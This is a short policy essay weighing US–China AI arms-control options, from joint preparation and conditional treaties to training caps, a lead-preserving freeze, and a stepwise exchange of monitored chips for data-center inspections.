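Joint preparation is the easiest proposal to justify. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to draft guidelines for managing very rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying limits. Both countries would gain an option they could use later, without having to slow down or trust each other much. The main drawback is that each would learn something about how the other monitors its industry.

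A conditional treaty could also leave both sides better off, provided they define the danger signs before either reaches them. It would be most useful if they also built the inspection system in advance. Otherwise the limits would take effect years before anyone could check compliance.

A mutual cap on training has stricter requirements. Both governments would have to believe that racing carries a serious risk of catastrophe, probably several percent or more, because otherwise the cap would destroy more value than it saved. They would also have to believe that inspectors would catch a large violation in time, or each would have to fear a breakout by the other. The United States would also have to accept that China would catch up.

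A freeze that keeps the American lead while chip controls continue is the hardest proposal to get China to accept, because China would gain only a lower risk. It might accept if it were very frightened, or if the alternative were much worse. But if China signed under pressure, it would have reason to leave as soon as it could make its own chips.

An exchange in small steps might avoid some of these problems. China could open a few data centers to inspection, and the United States could then allow it a limited number of monitored chips. China would get more chips for each further inspection. If either side cheated, the other would lose only what it gave in the latest step, so neither would need much trust to begin. The United States would keep a larger stock of chips for some years as insurance against a breakout, and China would have a schedule for reaching equal limits. American supporters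 of chip controls would correctly object that monitored chips still strengthen a rival. The exchange would benefit the United States only if it valued a slower and more visible race more than the months of lead it would give up by supplying those chips.
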